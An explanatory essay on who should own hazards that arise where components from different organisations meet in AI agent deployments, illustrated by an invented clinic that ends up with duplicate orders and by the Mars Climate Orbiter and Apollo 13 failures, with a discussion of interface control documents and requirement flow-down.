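# Assigning responsibility for hazards that cross organisational boundaries in AI agent deployments

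## Hazards at boundaries between organisations, and the parties to an AI agent deployment

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending a message or placing an order, and other software carries them out. The organisation that uses an agent usually owns only some of it. One company trains the model, another may write the software that runs it, others operate the databases, shops and mail services the agent acts on, and a cloud company supplies the computers. Some hazards come from the way two of these parts work together, and the organisations involved have to settle, before a hazard does harm, which of them will control it. Engineers in aerospace and defence have faced the same problem for decades, because aircraft and spacecraft also combine the work of many firms.

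In an invented example, a veterinary clinic uses an agent to keep its vaccine refrigerator stocked. One evening a nurse asks the agent to reorder a month's supply, which costs £1,500, and goes home. The model produces a correct order, and the agent software sends it to a wholesaler's ordering service. The service records the order at once, but the wholesaler is busy and the confirmation takes 40 seconds. The agent software's developer set it to wait 30 seconds for a reply, so it reports to the model that the request timed out. The model's developer trained it to retry after a temporary fault, so it issues the order again. The second confirmation is also late, and the model issues the order a third time. This time the confirmation arrives within 30 seconds, and the nurse gets a message that the agent has placed the order. The next morning the wholesaler delivers three months' supply, but the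 refrigerator holds only one month's, and £3,000 worth of vaccine spoils. The clinic required a person to approve any order above £2,000, but each order was for £1,500, so none needed approval.

Every owner in this story could test its own part against its own specification, and every part would pass.

### Hazards, mishaps and interfaces

A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to harm if nothing controls it, and a *mishap* is the harmful event that a hazard leads to. Both words come from US defence and NASA documents. *System Safety* (2012), the US Department of Defense standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, lists the harms as death, injury, occupational illness, environmental damage, and damage to or loss of equipment or property. The list has to be longer for AI agents because they can also leak private records or spend money that nobody meant them to spend.

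The spoiled vaccine was the clinic's mishap. The hazard had existed since the day the clinic connected its agent to the wholesaler, because a slow confirmation could turn one order into several. Somebody could have found it during the weeks when confirmations still came quickly.

An *interface* is any point where parts owned by different teams or firms affect each other. It includes timing, permissions and people as well as message format. The clinic's agent and the wholesaler's service agreed on how to write an order, and their problems came from timing (30 seconds against 40) and permissions (a limit on each order but none on the total). The Department of Defense requires its programmes to look for hazards at system interfaces, including human ones. An *interface hazard* arises from how two parts interact, and neither owner would find it by examining its own part.

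In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that such hazards account for a growing share of accidents. She points out that older methods of safety analysis look for components that fail, but software does not wear out or break as a valve does. It causes losses while doing exactly what its developers intended, usually because they misunderstood the system around it or overlooked one of that system's possible states. Leveson draws on accidents in refineries and chemical plants, which differ from software services in many ways, but the mechanism closely fits the clinic case. The developer of the agent software had planned for an order getting through or getting lost, but not for one getting through without any confirmation.

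An *ownership gap* exists when no party has accepted the duty to control a hazard. It can arise without negligence. It can be reasonable for the wholesaler to assume that customers will check before they order twice, for the software developer to assume that shops will reject duplicates, and for the clinic to assume that its suppliers have dealt with the matter between them. Leveson lists diffusion of responsibility and authority among the causes of the Texas City refinery explosion, even though that diffusion occurred within a single company.

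### The parts of an agent stack

The *agent stack* is the set of parts that make up a working agent, whoever owns them. Published accounts divide it differently. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that trains the Claude models, divides it into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides it into a model, a harness and a scaffold.

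The word "harness" is awkward for assigning responsibility because its meaning varies. Reid and colleagues use it for the software that turns the model's outputs into actions and returns the results, while Anthropic uses it for the instructions and guardrails that the model works under. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (United Nations University, 2026) includes both the software and its configuration. A software company may well write the program while its customer writes the instructions, so a duty placed on "the harness" would fall on both organisations. Here, *agent software* means only the program, and the customer's instructions count as the customer's own.

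The *model provider* trains the model and supplies access to it. It can change the model and see the requests that customers send and the actions that the model proposes in reply, but it sees little of what happens next. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls, each a single request by a model for some action. The study analysed each call separately because Anthropic has no reliable way to join a customer's separate requests into one session. The researchers could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place, or see any later human review inside a customer's own systems. Their estimate that 73% of calls had a person involved in some way therefore describes how the calls looked to the provider. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, where it owns the agent software as well as the model.

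The developer of the *agent software* decides how long the program waits for a reply, how often the model can repeat a request and which actions can be set to require a person's approval. The running program holds the fullest record in the stack, with every instruction, action and result, but its developer may not have that record because the program may run on a customer's machines. The record also doesn't cover what happens inside the tool. If the wholesaler doesn't reply, the record looks the same whether the order was lost or went through.

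*Tool providers* own the services that an agent can call, such as a payment system, a mail server or the wholesaler's ordering service. Many now connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that defines how a tool lists its functions and how agent software calls them and receives the results. A tool that follows the standard works with any agent software that does too, so neither owner has to write special code for the other, or even know that the other exists.

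A tool provider can see the requests that reach it and change how its tool handles them, but it usually cannot know why a request was made. This limit is deliberate in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose *Architecture* (2026) specifies that a tool's server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This protects users' privacy and keeps one bad tool from spying on the rest, but it also prevents the wholesaler from seeing that the second order followed a timeout. A change to the standard in July went further by removing sessions and making each request stand alone (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tool that needs to connect one call with the next can issue a reference for the model to hand back. The wholesaler could choose to use such references to make repeated calls harmless. One call would open an order and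 return a number, and another would confirm that number and have no further effect if it arrived again.

A shared protocol defines how two components communicate but leaves open most of what each may assume about the other. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification states that the protocol cannot itself enforce its security principles, which include getting the user's consent before any tool runs. It also tells developers to distrust a tool's description of its own behaviour unless it comes from a trusted server. Developers download the main MCP software kits nearly half a billion times a month, which gives some idea of how many connections people can now make without any contact between the components' owners.

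The *platform* is the computing service on which the agent runs. Its owner can see running programs, network traffic and accounts, and can cut off any of them or restrict what they can reach. The owner cannot tell what the clinic wanted, so three permitted calls to a permitted wholesaler look like normal business.

The *deployer*, here the clinic, uses the agent for its own purposes. It chooses the parts, writes the instructions and grants the permissions. Only the deployer sees the final outcome, in this case the boxes at the door. It usually cannot know how the model will behave in a situation that nobody has tried, or how a supplier has set a timeout. In an aerospace programme, an *integrator*, an organisation responsible for the combined system as distinct from its parts, would investigate both. A deployer often becomes the integrator without noticing. A clinic that buys a ready-made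 agent, for example, takes on the integrator's job without the means to do it. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, describe a growing trade in such agents, which organisations can buy without technical staff of their own.

The last party is the *user*, who gives the agent its task. Users see their own request, the agent's messages and any prompts for approval, and they can refuse or interrupt. They seldom know what the agent's tools are doing, and the other parties may count on them for more checking than they do. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the figure was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have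 moved from approving each step to monitoring the agent's work as a whole. That may be right for programmers at a screen, but a user who is away while the agent works, such as a nurse who has gone home, cannot monitor it.

In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh describe the same pattern in AI supply chains generally. Each party sees and controls what it manages, but typically nobody can observe all the components and how they interact. Other researchers call these supply chains non-modular because combining the parts can itself produce new effects. Neumann and Singh give the example of a support chatbot for a company's staff. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed", a database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a third-party service classifies the result as a mental health crisis, and the passing complaint results in a formal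 report.

They add that a test of the finished application may show that something went wrong without showing why. Even that would have helped the clinic. One trial order with a delayed reply would have produced three confirmations, which the clinic could have asked its suppliers to explain.

### Three senses of responsibility

The question "Who is responsible for the agent?" can mean three different things, and people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to all three.

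Responsibility can mean the *duty to control a hazard* before any harm occurs by doing something specific, such as making repeated orders harmless or capping the day's spending. Two parties may have to share this duty. For example, if the wholesaler issues order numbers, the agent software still has to store them and send them back.

It can mean the *authority to accept the risk that remains*. Controls rarely remove a hazard altogether, so somebody has to decide whether to operate with the *residual risk*. The engineer who builds a control generally has no power to make that decision. The Department of Defense requires the appropriate authority to accept the risks of a known hazard before the programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to it, and requires a record of the decision. This requirement applies to known hazards. Nobody at the clinic accepted the risk of triple orders,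 because nobody had written it down. Similarly, a manager who signs a general approval to "use the agent" has not accepted a risk that nobody has described.

Responsibility can also mean *liability*, the obligation to compensate someone afterwards. A court might order the software developer to pay for the clinic's vaccine, but the same 30-second timeout could keep producing duplicate orders for every other customer. A contract that makes the deployer "responsible for all actions of the agent" probably settles who pays, but it doesn't give the deployer access to the timeout.

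Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by how much governance the parties share. They ask that each agent have an identifiable party answerable for its actions, for the business process it carries out and for its guardrails. That is a sensible minimum, but in an agent stack the company answerable for a guardrail is often not the one able to change it. The main concern here is who has the duty to control a hazard and who has the authority to accept its risk. Liability is discussed where the prospect of paying changes what the parties do beforehand.

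### Why aerospace and defence, and what to ask of each case

Aerospace and defence programmes resemble agent deployments in the most important respect, which is that many contractors supply parts to one combined system and none can judge the safety of the whole from its own part. Many other industries share this structure, but these two stand out because investigators have published long reports on their accidents, including the memos, meetings and test records that show what each organisation believed about the others. A reader can see how a safety practice was meant to work and how it failed. The comparison with agent deployments has an obvious weakness, because a defence programme has a government customer that can write duties into every contract, whereas the clinic has a standard-form agreement with each supplier.

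Four questions apply to every case, whether it concerns a spacecraft or a shopping agent.

1. What did each party assume at the interface?
2. Who could have checked the assumption?
3. Who owned the hazard?
4. What did the parties change afterwards?

Assumptions come first because, according to Leveson, most accidents follow a planned or unplanned change in the assumptions that a design's safety depended on. At the clinic, the software developer assumed that no reply meant no order, the wholesaler assumed that every request was a fresh decision to buy, and the clinic assumed that a limit on each order would limit its spending. Any of them could have checked with a test order with a delayed reply, but none of them was responsible for the hazard. As for the last question, the clinic might add an instruction telling the agent never to order twice, which would protect only that clinic, and only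 while the model follows the instruction. If the wholesaler makes repeated confirmations harmless, every customer's agent is safe from that mistake, even if its owner has never heard of it.

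## Interface control documents and the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter

The clinic, its wholesaler and its software developer never wrote down how long a confirmation could take or what a second order meant. Aerospace programmes put such details in an *interface control document* (ICD), an agreed, version-controlled record of what crosses an interface and what each side must provide. A document of this kind specified the correct units for the data file that led to the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999, but the contractor's software used different ones.

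### From identifying an interface to verifying it

*Interface Management*, a chapter of NASA's systems engineering handbook, sets out a process for projects that divide their work among several parties, such as contractors and distant government teams. *Interface Management for a NASA Flight Project using Model-Based Systems Engineering (MBSE)* (Vipavetz, Shull and colleagues, 2016) describes how one project carried it out while developing a platform to hold experiments on the outside of the International Space Station.

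Engineers start by *identifying* the interfaces, going through the system's whole life and noting each point where it meets something the project does not control. The platform's list included the rocket, the station's power supply, the robotic equipment that would install it, and astronauts, who might touch a sharp edge on a spacewalk. Some interfaces are easy to miss. The platform's data could reach its own ground team only through the station and a NASA operations centre, so what looked like an internal link passed through other people's equipment.

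The engineers then write requirements in pairs, one for each side of the interface. If an instrument draws power from a spacecraft, the instrument must run on power with stated characteristics, and the spacecraft must supply power with the same characteristics. Vipavetz and colleagues reject the common formula that a system "shall interface per document XYZ", because it imposes an entire document at once and makes verification an enormous job. They give each requirement one named owner, who is responsible for it until someone has shown that the finished part complies.

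An *interface control document* (ICD) records the design that both sides have agreed, such as the connector, the voltage or the message format. NASA's *Training Manual for Elements of Interface Definition and Control* (Lalli, Kastner and Hartt, 1997) advises including only enough detail for an engineer to tell from the ICD alone whether the two parts will work together, even when both are at the worst end of their tolerances. Any further detail is a burden. The manual also advises the parties to sign early, when the document holds as little as a tenth of the information it needs. They record each gap, which the manual calls a *void*, with a due date and the name of whoever must fill it. A supplier that does not yet know a part's exact weight can promise a range, and the other side can design for that range in the meantime.

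Signing the ICD *baselines* it, making it the only official definition of the interface. The parties can then change it only through *change control*. Anyone on the project may request a change. A *custodian*, ideally someone with no stake in either side, assesses the effects of the change and circulates a notice with the old wording, the new wording and the reason. Where an interface needs approval from all sides, NASA requires unanimity. It also expects the project to keep a record of the assumptions behind each decision, including decisions to refuse a change.

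The last step is *verification*, in which each side shows by test, measurement or analysis that what it built matches the ICD. Lalli and colleagues recommend having an independent third party do this if possible.

Testing both sides of an interface together can be hard to arrange when they are never in the same laboratory. Jellicorse and Rahman, in *Assessment of the Orion-SLS Interface Management Process*, describe this problem for NASA's Orion spacecraft and the Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket that carries it. The teams had hoped to test both ends of each data exchange at once in Denver, but the rocket simulator there lacked some of the real controllers, so they decided to run each test twice, in Denver with Orion's electronics and in Huntsville with the rocket's. To make sure both laboratories ran the same test, they agreed beforehand on the flight situation, the quantities to measure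 and the values to expect. If both laboratories got the expected values, the two sides matched.

### The fields of the document

NASA publishes a template, the *Interface Requirements Document Outline*, for the document that holds the paired requirements. Some projects, such as Orion and SLS, keep that document separate from the ICD, and others combine the two. The template's main fields would suit either arrangement.

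| Field | What the parties write |
|---|---|
| Purpose and scope | Which interface the document controls, and between whom |
| Precedence | Which document prevails if this one conflicts with another |
| Responsibility and change authority | Who develops the contents, who approves them and who can approve a change |
| Applicable documents | Other binding documents, in their latest versions |
| Interface responsibilities | Where the boundary lies and what each side is responsible for |
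| Coordinate systems | The frame of reference on each side |
| Units, tolerances and conversion | The units of measurement, the permitted error and any conversion between systems |
| Requirements on each side | Mass, structure, fluids, power, signals, software and data, environment, human use |

The *precedence* clause matters because an engineer usually works from several documents. Without it, a programmer could in good faith follow a contractor's coding manual that specifies pounds, even though the interface document specifies newtons. The clause on *responsibility and change authority* prevents one side from altering the interface alone and identifies whom everybody else should ask. The template's software and data section covers message timing and error detection as well as format, so the clinic's suppliers would have had to state their timings of 30 and 40 seconds there.

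The template has no field for who will check that each side complies. NASA's handbook covers that in a separate appendix on the *verification matrix*, a table that lists every requirement and how to verify it. A project can therefore complete and sign an interface document without assigning anyone to test against it.

### Working groups, disputes and contracts

An *interface working group* brings together engineers from each side to draft the documents and settle disagreements before anyone signs. Lalli and colleagues say its members must have the power to commit their organisations, because otherwise the group could not agree on anything. The project office normally convenes the group. A contractor may chair it when the decisions do not bind the government, but must then report any interface problems.

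The group for Orion and SLS usually met every week. At first, specialist teams could propose changes without consulting it, and proposals that looked minor kept causing trouble for teams that had not seen them. The group then required teams to bring it every change, however small. Jellicorse and Rahman, who led the group, credit this rule with avoiding sizable costs and delays, though they give no figures. They also found that engineers who met in person, two or three times a year, often resolved disputes that long telephone conferences had not.

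If changes require unanimous agreement, any party can block one, so someone above the group has to be able to decide. NASA set up two joint boards for Orion, SLS and their ground systems. The chief engineers of the three programmes chair the board that controls technical matters, and the programme managers chair the board that controls cost and schedule. In US military programmes, the government arbitrates disputes that a working group cannot settle, including those that can only be solved by changing a contract.

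That last rule comes from *MIL-HDBK-61A*, a US military handbook on managing the configuration of equipment (its documented design and every later change to it). The handbook calls for the parties to an interface to be legally responsible, whether they manage it formally or informally, because technical agreements made with the best intentions "can break down in the face of fiscal pressure". For example, an engineer may promise another firm a test or a stronger part, and a manager with a shrinking budget may later cancel it. Firms that have a contract with each other can write the promise into it. Two contractors that each work for the government may have no such contract, so the handbook provides for an *associate contractor agreement* between them, which can also protect their trade secrets. Government bodies generally sign a memorandum of understanding.

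The handbook advises programmes to choose the simplest method that works, and does not recommend all these measures for every interface. Even with a contract, the parts may not match, as happened with the two organisations that flew Mars Climate Orbiter.

### The thruster file

Mars Climate Orbiter was to study the Martian weather and relay signals for Mars Polar Lander, which would arrive in December 1999. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), a NASA centre in California, managed the project, and the prime contractor, Lockheed Martin Astronautics, designed and built the spacecraft. After the launch on 11 December 1998, a separate operations project took over, in which Lockheed Martin's engineers monitored and commanded the spacecraft from Denver and JPL's engineers navigated it.

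The orbiter used spinning wheels to keep itself pointing the right way. Sunlight pressing on its single, off-centre solar panel made the wheels build up momentum, and the spacecraft fired small thrusters from time to time to remove it. Each firing pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. Ground software from the contractor calculated the *impulse* of each firing, which is force multiplied by time, and wrote it to a file. JPL's navigators used the file to update their estimate of the trajectory.

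The file's software interface specification, equivalent to an ICD, required the impulse in newton-seconds. As NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains, the software wrote it in pound-force seconds. The navigators assumed the file followed the specification.

One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of every thruster firing by a factor of 4.45. A hypothetical firing with an impulse of 1 pound-force second would change the spacecraft's velocity by that impulse divided by the spacecraft's mass, which was 629 kg at launch.

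| | Actual effect | Effect in the navigators' model |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse | 4.45 newton-seconds | 1 newton-second |
| Change in velocity | 4.45 ÷ 629 = 0.0071 m/s | 1 ÷ 629 = 0.0016 m/s |

The model's velocity estimate is off by about 0.0055 metres per second. Over 100 days, with nothing else acting on the spacecraft, this small error puts it about 47 km from where its navigators think it is.

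The orbiter also fired its thrusters for this purpose 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. They had experience with Mars Global Surveyor, which sunlight twisted less because its solar panels were symmetrical. Engineers had planned to flip the new orbiter every day to cancel the effect, but they later decided the flip was unnecessary and dropped it, and nobody told the navigators.

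### The approach to Mars

The spacecraft was to fire its main engine on 23 September 1999 and enter orbit around Mars. Its survival depended on its altitude at its first closest approach, and the navigators' estimates of that altitude kept falling.

| Stage | Altitude at first closest approach |
|---|---|
| Planned, when navigators computed the last scheduled course correction on 8 September | 226 km |
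| Estimated in the week after that correction | 150–170 km |
| Estimated about an hour before the engine burn | as low as 110 km |
| Lowest that engineers considered survivable | 80 km |
| Reconstructed afterwards with correct thruster data | 57 km |

The engine started on time. About four minutes later, 49 seconds before the spacecraft should have passed behind Mars, the radio signal disappeared and never returned. The orbiter either broke up in the atmosphere or passed through it and went back into orbit around the Sun.

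The final estimate of 110 km still appeared to leave a margin of 30 km. The team had a contingency plan for a fifth course correction, which could have raised the spacecraft, and people discussed using it shortly before the burn. But the tests and procedures for the correction were incomplete, and the commands already running on board left no time to make it. Changing the orbit might also have delayed the orbiter past the date when the lander needed it as a relay. NASA's investigators found that neither the navigators nor the spacecraft team fully understood how badly the correction was needed.

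### How the error lasted from launch to arrival

The contractor could have found the error before launch by running the software on a firing of known size and comparing the result with the specification. NASA's Board found that the software's developers and testers did not use the specification properly. It saw no sign that anyone had tested the software end to end and could not establish whether anyone had independently verified it. The developers needed more training in why the specification mattered. The project also did not recognise the software as critical to the mission, so it did not get the level of review that might have caught the error.

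Format errors hid the units error for the first four months of the flight, because there were so many that the navigators could not use the file. They relied on emails from the contractor to learn when the thrusters fired, and estimated the effects themselves. They began using the file in April 1999, after its format was corrected, and within a week they could see that it understated the effects of the firings.

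They could not easily tell by how much, because the thrusters pushed the spacecraft mostly sideways as seen from Earth. Navigators measure a spacecraft's speed from the shift in frequency of its radio signal, which shows only motion towards or away from Earth. The navigators' orbit calculations also hinted at a problem. The method that used only the frequency shift consistently put the spacecraft closer to Mars than the other methods did, and they never resolved the disagreement.

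The spacecraft's onboard software also calculated the velocity change from each firing, in the correct metric units, and transmitted the results to Earth. The Board thought that comparing these figures with the tracking data early on might have exposed the problem. The navigators did not learn that the figures existed until long after launch.

That gap in their knowledge dated from development, when a different team planned the navigation. The operations navigators joined shortly before launch, missed the main design reviews and took no part in testing the ground software. They expected the orbiter to resemble Mars Global Surveyor. They were flying that spacecraft and Mars Polar Lander as well, and before arrival only the team's leader and one navigator worked on Mars Climate Orbiter.

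When the navigators had doubts, they discussed them among themselves and by email. JPL had a formal procedure for reporting problems, called Incident, Surprise, Anomaly, which would have kept the matter open until someone resolved it. In its second report, *Report on Project Management in NASA* (NASA, 2000), the Board noted that nobody had used this procedure for the thruster data, and it placed this lack of discipline "at the heart of the mission's navigation mishap". Events after the loss support that judgement. On 27 September the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the velocity discrepancies, and the units error was discovered two days later.

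### Causes, recommendations and the missing duty

The Board named the use of the wrong units as the root cause and listed eight contributing causes. It published its findings on 10 November 1999, while Mars Polar Lander was still on its way to Mars, so it addressed its recommendations to that mission.

| Contributing cause | Main recommendations for Mars Polar Lander |
|---|---|
| Undetected errors in modelling velocity changes | Validate the models of small forces and compare several navigation methods |
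| Navigators unfamiliar with the spacecraft | Train them and give them a specialist in its attitude control |
| Fifth course correction not performed | Prepare and rehearse the correction, with criteria for using it |
| Systems engineering did not carry over from development to operations | Staff a systems engineering team with defined roles |
| Poor communication between parts of the project | Let anyone escalate a concern, and involve that person until it is closed |
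| Too few navigators | Add a third navigator and name backups |
| Inadequate training | Teach the whole team to use formal problem reports and identify critical ground software |
| Inadequate verification of ground software | Track every requirement, including those in ICDs, in a verification matrix, and have users sign off the software |

The Board also recommended auditing all data passing between the JPL navigators and the spacecraft operations team for compliance with the interface specifications.

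The specification made the contractor responsible for supplying the data in newton-seconds. JPL was formally responsible for part of the checking, because it was in charge of systems engineering and quality assurance during operations. But the operations project had no systems engineers or mission assurance staff, so nobody in it was carrying out this responsibility. The Board observed that a mission assurance manager could have made sure that the file met its specification. Responsibility was also unclear at the top of the project. When the Board asked "Who is the mission manager?", people hesitated, and one replied that the flight operations manager was acting like one without having the title.

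A written interface specification is effective only if someone is responsible for verifying that it is followed. The specification for the thruster file may have made the error harder to find, because it gave the navigators a good reason to trust the numbers. If the file had come with no stated units, they would have had to ask. NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), a training case based on the accident, also treats the need to verify that people have followed the requirements as its crucial lesson. It quotes Tom Gavin of JPL, who said that the problem was not the error but the failure "to look at it end-to-end and find it".

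Another explanation for the loss is underfunding. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) concluded that the project, which had to build both the orbiter and the lander, was underfunded by at least 30%. The two spacecraft together cost about as much as the single Mars Pathfinder mission. The shortage helps to explain the overworked navigators and the weak testing. It explains less convincingly why nobody compared one file with its specification, which would have been a small job for anyone told to do it. The assessment team also blamed the division of responsibility between one manager for development and another for operations. It recommended that the contractor have a formal duty to notify NASA and JPL of risks and of departures from accepted practice, since a customer with few inspectors depends on the contractor to report them.

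In a 1997 NASA training manual, published before the accident, Lalli and colleagues advised projects to test each side of an interface against its ICD. The manual drew on a working group that included JPL, but training material could not by itself make anyone on the Mars project responsible for that testing.

After the loss, the navigators corrected the software for Mars Polar Lander, which reached Mars on the right course but crashed on 3 December 1999. The assessment team's most probable explanation was a mismatch at another interface. When the lander's legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors probably sent a false touchdown signal, and the software shut off the engines while the lander was still in the air. Nobody had required the software to discard such signals. A full system test should have revealed the problem, but the sensors were wired incorrectly, and the team did not repeat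 the test with the correct wiring.

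## Apollo 13: a changed specification that did not reach the part

Apollo 13 left Earth on 11 April 1970 for what would have been NASA's third Moon landing. Nearly 56 hours into the flight, an oxygen tank failed in the service module, the part of the spacecraft that supplied the crew with oxygen and electricity. The three astronauts used the lunar module as a lifeboat and returned safely six days after launch.

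NASA's Apollo 13 Review Board (1970) traced the failure to a fire inside the tank, and the fire to two small heater switches that had failed on the ground two weeks before launch. Unlike the thruster software for Mars Climate Orbiter, which never matched its specification, the switches suited the power supply in the original specification. The prime contractor later revised the voltage, but nobody changed the switches to match.

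### From 28 volts to 65

NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston managed the development of the spacecraft, and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida prepared it for launch. The prime contractor, North American Aviation (later North American Rockwell), built the service module. It bought the oxygen tanks from Beech Aircraft, which bought their switches from Metals and Controls.

Each tank held 320 pounds (145 kg) of very cold oxygen. Two electric heaters inside kept the pressure up as the crew used the oxygen, and each heater had a thermostatic switch to cut its power at about 80°F (27°C). In flight, the heaters ran on the spacecraft's 28-volt supply. To bring newly filled tanks up to pressure faster at the launch site, North American built ground equipment that supplied 65 volts. *Apollo Spacecraft Program Management Systems*, part of an appendix to the investigators' report, gives the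 dates when each company passed its requirements to the next.

| Date | Specification | Voltage |
|---|---|---|
| November 1962 | North American to Beech, for the tank and heaters | 28 |
| 1963 | Beech to Metals and Controls, for the switches | 28 |
| February 1965 | North American to Beech, for a revised tank | 28 in the spacecraft, 65 from ground equipment |
| July 1965 | Beech to Metals and Controls, for switches for the revised tank | No change to the switch rating |

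The switches were rated for 30 volts. While closed, they could safely carry the current from the 65-volt supply, but they could not interrupt it. When a switch opens, current can jump the gap between its contacts as an electric arc. At 65 volts the arc was hot enough to weld the contacts together, so a switch opening to turn the heater off would leave it permanently on.

The wording of the 1965 revision may explain why Beech kept the old rating. According to the Apollo 13 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations, and Recommendations*, the revision called for 65 volts only while the launch staff were pressurising the tank. A tank at that stage is full of liquid oxygen, so the switches stay cold and closed. An engineer at Beech could have concluded that the switches would never have to open at 65 volts, and until March 1970 they never had to. But a protective switch has to work when something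 unusual happens, and nobody had made sure that the ground supply would be off then.

Christopher Kraft, NASA's former director of flight operations, later traced the accident to a decision not to follow up on a change order (The Register, 2020). The Review Board, however, called the mismatch between the switches and the ground equipment "a serious oversight in which all parties shared". It judged both companies' specifications for powering and protecting the heaters inadequate, and found that neither North American nor the Houston centre had checked one against the other.

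### Flow-down, and why a change is easier to lose

*Flow-down* means passing a requirement, or a change to one, from a customer through each tier of suppliers. Apollo had 25 prime contractors and more than 4,000 subcontractors and vendors, so NASA relied on each company to inform its own suppliers. In 1962 and 1963, North American passed the 28-volt requirement to Beech, which passed it to Metals and Controls. In 1965, the 65-volt requirement got only as far as Beech.

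An original specification is easier to pass on than a changed one because the supplier has not yet chosen any parts. To order its first switch, Beech had to choose a rating, which meant looking up the voltage. By 1965 it had a proven switch, an established supplier and a set of test procedures, all based on 28 volts. To carry out the change, someone had to work out which of these depended on the old figure. If that person overlooked one, work could continue because the old part still fitted and passed its tests.

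Each company also checks its own part against the version of the specification it holds. Metals and Controls could deliver a switch that met Beech's July 1965 order and was still wrong for the tank. North American had no obvious sign of trouble either, because it had asked for a tank that could be pressurised on 65 volts and Beech delivered tanks that could. It would have seen the same result if Beech had upgraded the switches.

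North American and Beech held design reviews in May and July 1965, and NASA joined them for a more detailed one in March 1966. All three inspected the first finished article in November 1966. None of them noticed the mismatch. The Apollo 13 Review Board's *Report of Project Management Panel* concludes that the design reviews gave too little attention to details inside the tank, including the switch ratings.

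Strict change control began only after the March 1966 review, when the drawings became the baseline. By then the mismatch was part of the approved design. NASA and North American had five levels of change approval between them, and Beech had its own board, but these boards reviewed only proposed changes, and nobody had proposed changing the switch.

Testing could still have exposed the problem. The Apollo 13 Review Board's *Report of Manufacturing and Test Panel* and main findings describe what each party checked.

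| Party | Check | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Metals and Controls | Temperatures at which the switch opened and closed, using 6.5 volts and about 0.1 amps | Too little power to weld the contacts |
| Beech, on the switch | Appearance on delivery, then opening and closing in an oven | The switch carried no heater current |
| Beech, on the tank | Heaters running on 65 volts of alternating current | The tank held enough cold oxygen to keep the switches closed |
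| North American | Electrical and pressure tests without liquid oxygen | No switch had to interrupt heater current |
| Kennedy Space Center | Switches stayed closed at −75°F (−59°C) as the tank warmed | Nobody checked that they opened at 80°F |

The ground equipment supplied about 6 amps at 65 volts, or 390 watts, while the switch maker's test used less than one watt. No company's specification called for warming a switch past 80°F with the ground supply connected. Testing a single switch this way would have exposed the fault, because the contacts welded shut when NASA ran that test after the accident.

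Tanks of essentially the same design had worked on every crewed Apollo mission from Apollo 7 to Apollo 12. This record was falsely reassuring because a switch would have had to open in flight only if a tank was almost empty, which had never happened.

### Eight hours of heating

The tank that flew on Apollo 13 had a second defect, which eventually exposed the first. A short tube in its filling line probably fitted loosely. In October 1968 workers at North American's plant in Downey, California, tried to lift out the shelf holding the tank without noticing that one bolt was still in place. The lifting equipment broke and the shelf dropped about 2 inches (5 cm), which may have knocked the tube out of position. The tank then passed its tests, none of which used liquid oxygen.

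On 23 March 1970, during a countdown rehearsal, the launch staff tried to drain both oxygen tanks to about half full by blowing gas in through one line to push liquid out through another. Tank 1 drained normally, but tank 2 remained 92% full, probably because the gas was escaping past the loose tube without pushing the liquid out.

The staff tried again on 27 March, and when the normal method failed they decided to boil the oxygen off. The Apollo 13 Review Board's *Review and Analysis of Apollo 13 Accident* describes the procedure they improvised. They ran the heaters on the 65-volt supply and turned on the tank's fans about an hour and a half later. After six hours the tank was still 35% full. They then raised the pressure to about 300 pounds per square inch, about 20 times atmospheric pressure, held it for a few minutes and released it. After five of these cycles the tank was empty, and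 the heaters had run for about eight hours.

When the switches reached 80°F, they began to open with 65 volts across them for the first time. They almost certainly welded shut, and the heaters kept running. Later tests showed that parts of the heater assembly could have reached about 1,000°F (540°C), hot enough to crack or burn away the Teflon insulation on the nearby fan motor wires. NASA's *Anomaly Investigation* (1970), the Houston centre's separate inquiry, also concluded that the emptying procedure had made the switches fail in the closed position.

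The temperature gauge's scale ended at 84°F (29°C). The tank passed that temperature early in the procedure, and the staff could not tell how hot it became after that. Even so, a reading above 80°F meant that the switches should have opened. An ammeter on the heater control panel would have shown that current was still flowing, but nobody used it to check the switches.

The launch staff assumed the switches were protecting the tank, and they kept within the limits they had. Houston's test specification allowed 65 to 85 volts and 9 to 17 amps, with no time limit. Its writers did not know that the switches could not open safely at those voltages. North American's specification had called for 65 volts only during pressurisation, but the limits used at Kennedy allowed the same voltage for emptying a tank. The switch maker had therefore not received the full requirement, and the people operating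 the heaters had not received the important condition that restricted 65 volts to pressurisation.

### The decision to fly

The launch staff filled tank 2 partway on 30 March without difficulty, but they again needed the heaters to empty it. Managers then had to decide whether to replace the tank. Changing the shelf would take at least 45 hours and could damage other equipment. *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a NASA history of the lunar missions, adds that they faced a possible one-month delay.

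Houston drew up seven questions to answer before the decision. Most concerned the loose tube, and Beech's engineers correctly showed that a short circuit caused by the tube would release too little energy to do damage. None of the questions covered what eight hours of heating might have done to the tank.

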